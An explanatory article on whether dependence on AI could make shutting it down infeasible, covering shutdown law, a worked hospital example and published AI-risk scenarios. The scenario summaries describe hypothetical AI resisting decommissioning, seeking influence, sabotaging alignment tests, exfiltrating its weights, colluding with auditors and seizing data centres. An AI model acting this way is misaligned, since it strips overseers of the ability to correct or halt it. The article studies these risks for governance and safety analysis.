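# Whether growing reliance on AI makes shutting it down infeasible

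## What it takes to switch off an AI system that people rely on

People who rely on an AI system might have a working off switch and the legal right to use it, and still leave the system running because too much would break without it. Researchers in AI safety and governance disagree about how likely this is, whether there is a point of no return after which humans can no longer correct course, and whether it could happen with AI that does only what its users want. Much of the technical work on shutdown deals with a different problem, AI systems that resist, for instance by disabling their own off switch.

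Shutdown means deliberately stopping an AI system from running, and it can vary widely in scale. A hypothetical hospital buys all its AI from one supplier, whose model books appointments and staff shifts, ranks arriving patients by urgency (triage), and writes and retrieves patient records. Real arrangements are more complicated. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a case in which a records platform, a dictation supplier and the maker of a sepsis-warning model all serve one hospital, and a change to the dictation product harms the sepsis model's maker and eventually patients.

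### Training and inference

Training makes a model by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network performs well on a very large body of examples. Inference is running the finished model, which happens with every request, such as when a hospital nurse types in symptoms and the model returns a triage priority. These are separate computations, so a developer can stop one without stopping the other. If the hospital's supplier halts training, its next model is delayed but the current triage system is unaffected. Halting inference stops the triage system immediately, although the weights still exist and the supplier could restart the service.

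Regulators have focused mostly on training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the thresholds that governments have set. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and a United States order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither threshold creates any duties for running a trained model (inference). Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit them to delay development or withhold a release in some circumstances, but that none provides for halting a model already in use.

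Inference matters far more than training to the question of reliance, because stopping inference disrupts everyone who has arranged their work around the model, whereas pausing training delays the developer and costs it money. A company's willingness to pause training is therefore weak evidence that it would switch off a product its customers need.

### Four levels of shutdown

The smallest case is switching off one AI agent, which is a model joined to a program that lets it act, for example by sending messages or editing a database. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent starts double-booking operating theatres. Because the program around the model is ordinary software, the hospital can stop the agent without asking anyone, by revoking its passwords or closing its account. Bookings then stop, while triage and records continue. However, Perez counts at least six places where someone could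 halt a running agent: the model, its connections to other tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath them and the power supply. Different firms control these places, and a halt at any one of them leaves something behind, such as appointment letters that have already been sent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes more generally between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of.

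The developer normally decides whether to withdraw a model, and a withdrawal affects every customer at once. Governments can sometimes force one. The European Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and refusal can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department export-control order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages by 1 July. If the hospital's supplier lost its main model in this way, it would probably offer an older one. The triage system would keep running, but its rankings would come from a model that nobody at the hospital had checked.

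Closing one company's services also removes the older model. The company can do this itself, and some governments can order it. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators may suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct violations or the circumstances are serious. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, though Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in an actual emergency. He finds no AI-specific US law that lets anyone halt a system in operation. When a company's services close, the hospital loses scheduling, triage and records together. The supplier's other customers lose service too, and they all look for a replacement in the same week.

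Halting AI across a whole economy would mean acting on data centres, chips or electricity, and none of the laws in force that Perez surveyed covers these. Sources disagree on how hard this would be. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems, so long as they stay inside data centres. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems stay inside data centres. Ansari points out that developers can now pack capabilities that used to need a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can cut them off. In an economy-wide shutdown, the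 hospital would lose its own AI, any rival supplier's AI that it kept in reserve, and the AI that its drug wholesaler and ambulance dispatchers use.

### Ability, authority and feasibility

People who say that AI "can always be switched off" may be referring to technical ability, legal authority or practical feasibility. Somebody has the technical ability if they can make the system stop, and the legal authority if they may lawfully stop it or order it stopped. Switching it off is practically feasible if the people with that ability and authority could accept the consequences.

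The hospital's director has the ability and the authority to stop using the triage tool. In the European Union, she may soon have a duty to do so as well. If the tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the hospital must suspend its use on finding reason to think it dangerous. Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to defer the main high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028 (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*). Even with the ability and a duty to stop using the tool, she may not do so on a Friday night with forty people in the waiting room.

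Most evidence about stopping AI concerns ability and authority. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them no stop occurred. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, the missing element was mostly the authority to act for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and agents. These figures do not measure dependence. His article's closest measure of unwillingness comes from aviation, where only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around that the rules require. The pilots have the controls and the instruction to go around, but nearly all of them continue the approach. They do not depend on that particular landing, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows that people with both the ability and the authority to stop may still not decide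 to.

Whether a shutdown is feasible also depends on how it is done. Anyone can stop an escalator with little danger, but cutting power to a chemical plant all at once can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. Perez uses both as models for thinking about AI. The hospital is closer to the plant, because someone has to export the records before access ends and assign nurses to triage before the tool is switched off.

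### Reliance, dependence and the cost of withdrawal

Reliance is the use of AI for a task, whether or not the task could still be done without it. Dependence is reliance where losing the AI would cause serious harm because no adequate substitute is ready. Two hospitals may use the same triage tool for the same number of patients, yet only one may depend on it because the other has a fallback, meaning people, older software or another AI model that can take over when the tool stops.

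The withdrawal cost is the total harm that removing the system causes, given the fallback and the notice available. A rough formula shows how the parts fit together. Let T be the number of days needed to bring a full replacement into service, N the days of notice, and f the share of the harm that trained staff can prevent in the meantime with paper forms and older software. If a day with no scheduling, triage or records counts as one day of full disruption, the disruption during the gap is

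(1 − f) × (T − N),

or zero if the notice is longer than the replacement takes. The table assumes that finding and installing a new supplier takes 180 days, that a second supplier already under contract could take over in 10, and that trained staff prevent 80% of the harm. These numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Notice | No fallback | Trained staff only | Second supplier only | Both |
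|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 180 | 36 | 10 | 2 |
| One month | 150 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| One year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Days of full disruption at the invented hospital.*

A month's notice closes the gap entirely for a hospital with a second supplier but does little for one that has prepared nothing. The formula overstates the benefit of a second supplier because it counts all days equally. Ten days without any triage at the start could kill people, whereas trained staff can help from the first minute. The formula also leaves out effects that last beyond the gap, such as new wages, or worse care if the replacement is worse than the AI was. A hospital given a year's notice avoids the emergency but may still face a large bill.

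Which fallbacks count depends on the level of shutdown. A second supplier protects the hospital if the first closes, provided that the two do not run on the same underlying model. It gives no protection against a halt across the economy, in which case T becomes the time needed to hire and train people, which could be years. Shelby, writing about British finance, observes that when a sector builds its services on the same few models, it acquires a shared dependency that no single firm can see. He also distinguishes the quality of an AI system from a firm's ability to work without it, which firms tend to confuse. A system may be accurate, fair and well documented and still be a severe liability because the firm has never rehearsed working without it.

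There are reasons to expect that institutions will have too little to fall back on when an AI system is switched off. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that since failing to use the best system harms patients, every institution will be morally obliged to adopt the same one, which will give medicine a single point of failure. The paper suggests having a second system, but this would use money that could have treated patients, and the probability of the failure it guards against is extremely hard to estimate. A hospital manager could easily justify hiring more nurses instead of paying for a standby contract. According to Perez, neither the existing rules on continuity of service nor the new AI laws require hospitals, banks or utilities to keep essential services going when AI stops. He proposes a duty to maintain a defined minimum, which for a hospital would include enough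 capacity to triage patients.

### Controllers who know they should act

Safety engineering has the fullest description of a person who could stop an AI system and believes it necessary, but does not do it. The STAMP method (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats accidents as failures of control. A controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and tries to keep the process within safe limits. Analysts use STAMP's companion technique, STPA, to list the ways a necessary command might never come, or come at the wrong time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to AI, with humans as the controllers and emergency shutdown among the commands.

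In one scenario, Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who recognise that they ought to take a system offline or restrict it but are unwilling to. They trace this unwillingness to four kinds of dependence. Dependence is economic when an organisation needs the AI for revenue or to keep up with competitors, and operational when taking the system offline would disrupt critical services. It is political when powerful people have invested in AI and resist limits on their returns, and psychological when decision-makers have staked money and reputation on a project and find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong. At the hospital, the obstacles might be the savings from a smaller clerical staff, an emergency department that could not sort its patients without the system, a health minister who paid for the scheme, and a director who championed it.

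The scenario places the fault in the controller. It doesn't require the AI to misbehave strategically, since other scenarios in the scheme cover AI that ignores commands. But the paper is conceptual, with no cases or frequencies, and it uses "dependence" more loosely than the definition above. Only the operational form, and part of the economic one, involves harm from the lack of a substitute. A minister's embarrassment is a reason not to act even if the fallback is excellent and patients would lose nothing. A second supplier and well-drilled nurses would therefore reduce operational dependence, but the minister would still have that reason not to act.

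The decision is also difficult because refusing to shut a system down is sometimes correct. If the triage tool misranks a few patients a year and withdrawing it tomorrow would mean weeks of disorder, the director should probably keep it while she prepares a replacement. She has to estimate whether keeping the tool would do more harm than withdrawing it. Shutdown becomes infeasible in the sense that matters when the harm of withdrawal has grown so large that hardly any danger she could credibly demonstrate would outweigh it. She might then reason well at every step and still be unable to respond to a danger that is real but hard to prove.

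### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Scenarios and philosophical arguments can show that a route from reliance to infeasible shutdown is coherent, and which step is most open to challenge, but not how probable the route is. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out what follows from assumed rates of adoption and skill loss, including whether recovery fails beyond some threshold, but the conclusions are only as reliable as those rates. Experiments on people who lose AI help come closest to measuring f in the formula above, but they usually cover one task over a short period, and how well an organization such as a hospital functions depends on more than its staff's individual skills.

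Usage statistics mostly measure reliance, and measuring dependence also requires facts about substitutes. Actual withdrawals and outages show the losses when a single model or company's service stops, mostly over hours or weeks. Nobody has observed a halt across an economy, so claims about one are extrapolations. The most direct evidence of willingness to shut systems down is the conduct of companies and governments after the incidents of 2026, since it shows what people with authority did when stopping meant heavy losses. Bills that would require an emergency shutdown capability are weaker evidence of willingness, because a legislature can pass them without ever facing the losses from a shutdown.

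## Catastrophe scenarios and what each says about shutdown

Much of the argument about whether people would shut down AI they rely on has taken the form of scenarios, detailed accounts of one way the future might go. AI safety researchers write them to work out how a disaster could happen and where somebody might have prevented it. The best-known scenarios differ on who could still stop the systems, when stopping would cease to be practical, and what would hold people back. The obstacle may be a rival country that carries on regardless, or a population whose survival depends on the machines. In other scenarios, nobody is sure anything is wrong, or a president orders a shutdown after copies of the AI have already reached other countries.

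### Prosperity with no agreed alarm

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two disasters that unfold more slowly than the usual scenario, in which a malicious AI takes its creators by surprise. Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks either could happen if developers never learn to make AI systems try to do what people want.

In one of these scenarios, Christiano expects more capable AI to widen the gap between goals that are easy to score and goals that matter. Machine learning improves by trial and error, which requires a score. A campaign can try many ways of persuading a man to vote for a candidate and keep the ones that work, but he cannot use trial and error to find out whether her victory would help create the society he wants. For example, police forces would bring down complaints and reported crime partly by hiding their own failures. If managers judge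 a hospital's triage system by recorded waiting times, the system could improve its record by starting the clock later.

At first, people notice such failures and change the measures. As the economy grows more complicated, correcting the measures becomes too hard for people to reason through, so they hand that job to machine learning too, which again optimizes for something easy to score. Millions of automated systems, each optimizing for a simple goal, then work against large-scale reforms.

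In Christiano's story, people can still shut AI down. He allows that some states "may really put on the brakes", but he expects them to fall behind rapidly, economically and militarily. In the countries that carry on, people do get richer for a while, and educated opinion is divided over whether things are going well. He thinks there may be no particular moment when a consensus forms that things have gone wrong. That makes a shutdown hard even to propose, because whoever proposes it has to explain why it should happen now.

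The prospect of falling behind their rivals deters these states, whereas the hospital's problem is the disruption of withdrawing AI. A country could keep enough nurses and clerks to manage without AI, suffer no disruption on the day of the shutdown, and still be poorer and weaker than its neighbours ten years later. A fallback doesn't prevent that, but an agreement among rivals to stop together might, though each would still have to deal with the disruption of its own withdrawal.

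Christiano made the role of rivalry explicit in a later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, machine learning runs factories, warehouses and construction, and designs new machine learning systems. Humans can no longer judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge it by its results. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Developers respond by penalising any fraud discovered later and adding more audits and sensors, and these repairs work.

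Midway through the scenario, people still understand enough that they "could shut the whole thing down", or at least leave the new factories idle while experts examine them. But a country that did this alone would have to accept "military irrelevance", and AI systems provide good forecasts of what would happen to the United States if it stopped while China continued. The public is frightened, but it has beautiful new houses and excellent products and cannot point to any clear harm.

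Stopping becomes harder after that. Untraceable drones begin to threaten cities, so every city needs automated defences. Governments then build a surveillance and record-keeping system that holds attackers accountable, but no human fully understands it. Although Christiano doesn't spell this out, a country that shut down its AI at this stage would lose its protection against everyone else's. People also lose the ability to recognise a good reason to stop. Auditing systems trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would follow, while other auditing systems always report that all is well. Eventually the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. For much of the story humans are physically able to shut the systems down but don't, and they lose that ability only at the end.

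Christiano guesses that going from a slightly strange economy to runaway progress would take between 3 and 30 years. The story assumes about three years, which he thinks is a bit fast. He would find a slower version much less frightening because people would have time to solve the technical problems. The effect of a slower pace on dependence on AI is less clear. A hospital would have more time to arrange a fallback, but more of its experienced staff could retire or forget how the work was done.

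### From sudden failure to deliberate shutdown

In the second disaster in *What failure looks like*, AI systems seek influence, meaning they behave in ways that tend to preserve or expand their own power. Training searches through many possible patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would have reason to score well, because people give more work to systems that perform well. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas far fewer match what developers intended. Christiano suggests that because training modifies successful systems gradually, developers might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still considers it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default. Screening them out is difficult because selecting systems that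 seem harmless favours any system that is good at seeming harmless.

Such systems gain influence at first by selling useful services and giving sensible policy advice, which leads more people to consult them. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money or a law enforcement system resists being decommissioned. Eventually society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail at once from a shared cause. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave in response to the shock, which makes it worse and exposes more systems to conditions unlike those they were trained for.

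Christiano is writing about failure, so extending his scenario to deliberate shutdown is an inference. In a cascade, systems fail without notice and in no useful order, and the ones still running may be hostile. A government that planned a shutdown could choose the date, begin with the least critical systems, train staff beforehand, and switch systems back on if people began to die. A society that could not survive a sudden failure might therefore still be able to wind down its AI over several years.

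The inference is much stronger for an emergency, when officials learn of a danger and have only hours to act. Shutting AI down would then cause much the same loss as the failure they hoped to prevent. The loss could be greater, because a complete shutdown would also stop systems that would have kept working.

In this account, dependence also helps cause the danger. While society can still recover from a failure, an influence-seeking system gains more by behaving well, because people would remove it if it misbehaved. Once society can't recover, the system may keep more influence by misbehaving than by cooperating. Christiano doubts that unaided humans could withstand such a failure without a deliberate, large-scale effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines, which he says "might itself be very expensive". The hospital manager who would rather hire nurses than pay for a standby supplier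 faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

He also describes a version with no visible catastrophe. As armies, police forces and government departments automate, their leaders may one day give an order and find that nothing happens. They would still have the legal authority to shut the systems down, but not the technical ability. In a comment under the post, Carl Shulman objected that this wording leads readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies. He argued that by then every effective army would be robotic, and that humanity could not defeat those armies even if united. If he is right, military force finally rules out a shutdown in this story, although dependence may have kept people from acting earlier.

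### Shutdown as civil war

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which governments consider shutting AI down but decide against it because people depend on it. "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many actors, and Critch wanted a story in which no single human or machine causes the disaster.

Critch's production web scenario starts with software that helps managers run companies. Managers find that they can automate nearly all of their own work, and companies that decline to do so fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, until they form a production web that can operate without anything from outside companies. Within a few years, most human employees have left with generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful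 and very cheap. Each company roughly maximises production in its own sector, and even worried board members cannot tell whether their company is serving humanity or only appeasing it.

Critch gives three versions of the story. In one, the companies abandon ordinary money for digital currencies, so regulators have no records of what the companies are doing. In another, the banks automate and keep pace, and governments demand detailed reports on spending and its purpose. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to close the production web and return to an economy run by people. The governments find no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and "the people depending on them to survive, so no shutdown occurs".

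This is dependence in the strict sense, because people would die for lack of a substitute. The governments appear to have the legal authority for a shutdown, and may have the physical means if they are prepared to fight. The courts in Critch's scenario also make a shutdown harder, because they judge companies largely by their effect on consumers, and cheap goods make it hard to prove harm. By the time everyone accepts that the companies' aims threaten human survival, the factories are also well defended. Critch doesn't say how much each obstacle contributes, and a reader who doubted that people would starve could still believe that the factories' defences would prevent a shutdown. Critics also dispute whether companies whose AI did what their shareholders wanted would end up in this position.

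Critch's main point is that switching off one AI agent, model or company would open a gap in the market for a competitor to fill. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one member away. On this view, the smaller shutdowns are feasible but don't help. Only a halt across the economy would work, and that would threaten people's survival. Critch proposes reducing the competitive pressure, but he offers no detailed plan.

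### Stopping one model in time

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which one company and a few government officials make the decisive choice, and events unfold within months. The company is OpenBrain, an American firm whose AI does most of its research, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In August 2027, officials and OpenBrain agree to set up an emergency system to shut down any data centre where someone detects something suspicious.

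In September, tests at OpenBrain suggest that its best model, Agent-4, is working against the company. Adding random noise to copies of the model improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as though the unaltered model had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also pick up frequent signs of two topics, deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor, Agent-3. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company.

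The committee could have gone back to Agent-3, which would have slowed the research without ending it, although Agent-4 was by then running much of OpenBrain's daily work and its cybersecurity. The majority voted to keep using Agent-4 mainly because of the race with China and doubt about the evidence. The result would have changed if two members had voted the other way, and AI 2027 has a second ending in which the company does shut Agent-4 down.

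In the ending of AI 2027 where the race continues, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, which starts advising senior officials in December 2027. AI 2027 says that losing access to it will soon feel "as disabling as having to work without a laptop", and like being abandoned by one's best friend. Humans could probably still have shut it down at that point, which is why Agent-5 doesn't attempt a coup, but AI 2027 also calls this probably the last month in which they had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. By mid-2028 officials nearly always accept Agent-5's recommendations and the monitoring no longer works. Only then does OpenBrain release Agent-5 to the public, and it begins to transform the economy. The dependence of a small group of officials on an adviser they liked and trusted therefore mattered more than the economy's dependence on AI. Businesses had been using weaker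 models for some time, but the deepest economic dependence came too late to explain why nobody stopped the AI.

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a variation, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It drops the assumption that Agent-4 wouldn't resist being shut down, and it gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. People in this scenario are far more willing to shut AI down. When a model called Neuro-2 removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software and four intensive-care patients die, its maker takes it off the market immediately. The scenario doesn't describe how the businesses that had automated entire operations managed without it.

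In October 2027, government tests of Agent-4 are ambiguous, but officials conclude that the model is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy. By then, Agent-4, which handles much of OpenBrain's security, has already allowed Chinese hackers to steal its weights. DeepCent later freezes its own copies, but only after the model has sent its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. In November, the model arranges for the weights to appear on public websites, where any government with enough computing power can obtain them.

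Agent-4 then offers its help to dozens of governments. It expects a better reception from them than it had from Washington and Beijing, because only the United States and China have another advanced model and so lose less by giving this one up. Other countries fear that they will fall behind without it. Similarly, the hospital with a second supplier can act on a warning that a neighbour with only one would have to ignore.

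*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the team behind *AI 2027*, describes a future in which people keep the ability to turn back. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree in it on a verified ban on runaway improvement by AI systems. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade that includes "keeping the whole thing reversible", though economic growth still roughly doubles every year. Kokotajlo has argued publicly for a deal of this kind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports his view that companies should be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check what they are doing. Verification would remove the fear that a rival is racing ahead in secret, which deters people from shutting AI down in several of the other scenarios. But an economy growing that fast would presumably come to rely heavily on AI, and a treaty between governments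 would not by itself give hospitals a backup if AI were shut down.

### Dependence on mediocre AI

The AI does not have to be very capable. One writer, who doubts most accounts of AI catastrophe, imagines a future in which companies replace human experts with AI that never matches them. An architecture firm replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. The buildings are cheap and bad, with pipes in the wrong places and permanent mould, but the developer makes a profit and the tenants have nowhere else to go. Other industries follow. Investors and governments have put so much money into AI that they cannot let it fail, and its owners control most of the media where people might complain.

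Someone could switch these systems off at any time, and the systems would not resist, but the human fallback disappears. Airports dismiss 90% of their air traffic controllers and keep the rest to correct the software's mistakes, while electricity companies lose the people who understood the market. In the formula from the hospital example, f falls as experienced staff leave, and T grows to the time needed to train new ones. People who have always asked a chatbot what to think are also less likely to notice that they need experts. The scenario ends when an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

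The writer considers this scenario very unlikely because it would take an extreme concentration of political power to hold off the public backlash, and many people already distrust technology companies. But it requires much less of the AI than the other scenarios, and it could happen even if the AI had only good intentions. Better AI systems would not necessarily prevent it if people's confidence in them grew faster than the systems improved.

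### How the answers compare

| Scenario | Who could still stop the AI | When stopping ceases to be practical | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, measurement | Individual states, within their borders | No identifiable moment | Falling behind rivals; no agreement that anything is wrong |
| *What failure looks like*, influence-seeking | Human institutions, for as long as the systems obey | By inference, once society could not survive many systems failing together | Harm from the loss; later, systems that ignore orders |
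| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Rival states acting together | As humans lose the ability to understand and check the automated economy | Military competition; later, no way to recognise a real warning |
| Critch's production web | Governments, at the price of civil war | Once people need the companies to survive | Dependence; later, well-defended factories |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A committee, then senior officials | About the end of 2027 | Rivalry with China, inconclusive evidence, trust in the AI |
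| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | The President, who gives the order | Once copies are beyond American control | Copies abroad; governments with no other advanced model |
| Mediocre AI | Companies and governments throughout | As experts leave and nobody replaces them | Money already invested, political influence, missing expertise |

Critch's production web and the mediocre-AI story most directly support the idea that reliance alone could prevent a shutdown. The other scenarios combine reliance with rivalry, uncertainty or active resistance by the AI, and some of them could end the same way without the reliance. In *AI 2027*, for example, the committee might well have voted the same way even if Agent-4 had been easy to replace.

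### How much weight scenarios can bear

Anyone writing a scenario has to decide who knows what, and when, which exposes gaps that can go unnoticed in a general argument. Kokotajlo and colleagues held about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than 100 people and discarded complete drafts. This work can draw attention to specific questions, such as how much evidence a committee would want before giving up its best model.

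Every added detail makes a story less likely. Christiano places his 2021 story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of four scales: how hard alignment is, how competently society responds, how bad the outcome is, and how little trouble comes from inner alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goal it was trained on. If the scales were independent, a future at least that extreme on all four would have a probability between 0.01% and 0.16%. They are not independent, so the figure only illustrates how quickly added details lower the probability. A broad family of similar stories could still be likely even if each one is improbable. *AI 2027* qualifies its dates in a similar way, explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year in its forecasts at publication and that the median estimates were somewhat later.

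Some of the agreement among the seven scenarios comes from writers reading one another's work, so they are not seven separate forecasts. Christiano decided to post his 2021 story after reading Critch's, which he calls similar in many ways, and he credits a wider community with refining such stories over time. The 2026 scenario borrows its main characters and calendar from *AI 2027*.

A story's purpose also affects how it treats shutdown. An author describing a catastrophe has to rule out every chance of preventing it, so any attempt to switch off the AI must fail, come too late or never happen. The other ending of *AI 2027* includes a successful shutdown, and *Plan A*, by the same team, includes reversibility, because their plots called for them. A failed shutdown in a catastrophe scenario is therefore weak evidence that shutdown would fail in reality. The author's reason for the failure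 is more useful, because other people can check whether it applies in the real world.

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, listed dangers that the post omits or barely mentions, including AI propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane. Christiano replied that he was describing only what happens if developers fail to make AI try to do what people want. He added that a story close to business as usual lets readers separate doubts about whether there is any risk at all from doubts about aggravating factors such as war. Dai worried that readers of a vivid account of one danger may think it is the main or only one unless the author stresses that it is one among many. This worry also applies to shutdown. Someone who has only the *AI 2027* committee in mind will want better tests for misaligned models, but those tests would do little for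 a government whose citizens would starve if it closed Critch's factories.

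## The gradual disempowerment argument

The governments in Critch's production web want to close the automated companies but can't do it without a civil war. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that a government might never want to close such companies. They describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their work, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies, officials and consumers would cause this by following ordinary incentives. The six researchers released the paper in January 2025, and a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

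### Why institutions serve people

People influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit control, and they think a less visible influence may matter more. Institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content even when nobody is protesting. They call this implicit alignment, where an institution is "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want.

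Patients have explicit control over a hospital when they complain about unsafe care or vote against the health minister. But managers who wanted to cut corners would also need nurses to carry out the plan, and some nurses would refuse. If software ran the wards, the managers would no longer need the nurses' consent. On this account, states also depend on people's cooperation. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even dictators need police who will follow orders. Cultural beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, but this limit would weaken if AI systems could spread such beliefs without human help.

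Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument as six claims, only some of which describe the world as it is.

| Claim, paraphrased | Observation or prediction |
|---|---|
| 1. The economy, the state and other large systems give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. | Observation, though disputed |
| 2. People keep these systems aligned by deliberate action and by being needed. | Observation about deliberate action; a theory of history about being needed |
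| 3. If the systems need people less, both influences weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. | Prediction |
| 4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | Observation that such rewards exist; prediction about AI |
| 5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others. | Observation about past influence; prediction about AI |
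| 6. If the systems drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps to survive. | Prediction |

The third claim is conditional, and the six claims don't include the prediction that institutions will come to need people less. The paper argues for that separately, so a reader could accept all six and still expect human work to remain valuable.

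Rentier states, which get most of their income from a natural resource such as oil, are the closest thing to a test of the third claim. They need little tax from their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate how a government can become more independent of its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments fund extensive public services while allowing little political opposition. Citizens with little leverage can evidently be well off if their rulers choose to provide for them. Norway was a democracy with a working tax system before it found oil, and it remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive an influx of oil income if they already exist.

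### How people would stop being needed

The paper starts from two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. The figures overlap because one measures spending and the other income, and workers spend much of what they earn. Kulveit and colleagues take them as evidence that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI did most of the work, labour's share of GDP would fall. The share from consumer spending would fall too unless households had other income, such as dividends or government payments.

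As in Critch's story, much of the pressure to replace people comes from competition. AI is also easier to scale, since a hospital needs years to train another triage nurse but can quickly run another copy of its triage software. Gaps in governance add to the pressure. Employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and follow safety rules, while the paper describes AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum". That overstates the case for Europe, where the AI Act was already law, but the Act imposes nothing like a payroll tax on software.

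Anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, matters most for shutdown. A school-leaver who thinks software will soon do triage has little reason to train for it, and a hospital that expects the same has little reason to pay for the training. Both may act years before the software is good enough. The resulting shortage of nurses then makes the software necessary, even if the forecast was too optimistic, and makes withdrawing it more disruptive, just as the loss of experienced staff does. Unlike deskilling, in which people lose an ability through disuse, anticipatory disinvestment can cause a shortage at a hospital that has never used AI.

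Rising wages could hide the change. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Even after that, people might live comfortably on dividends or government payments while directing a shrinking share of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would be harder to miss, because AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities.

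### A government that lives on AI profits

Suppose a government worried about AI wants to halve its use across the country. It raises 100 billion a year, of which 60 billion comes from taxes on AI profits, 25 billion from taxes on wages and 15 billion from everything else. Because many people no longer have jobs, it pays households a basic income costing 50 billion, which leaves 50 billion for hospitals, schools, defence and other spending. If halving AI use halves the tax from AI profits, total revenue falls to 70 billion, leaving only 20 billion after the basic income. To fill the gap, taxes on wages would have to bring in 55 billion instead of 25 billion, while employers were still looking for people able to do the work AI had been doing.

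The numbers are invented, but they show how losing revenue would add to the withdrawal cost. The public hospital would need money to hire nurses to replace its triage software just as the government lost the revenue to pay them.

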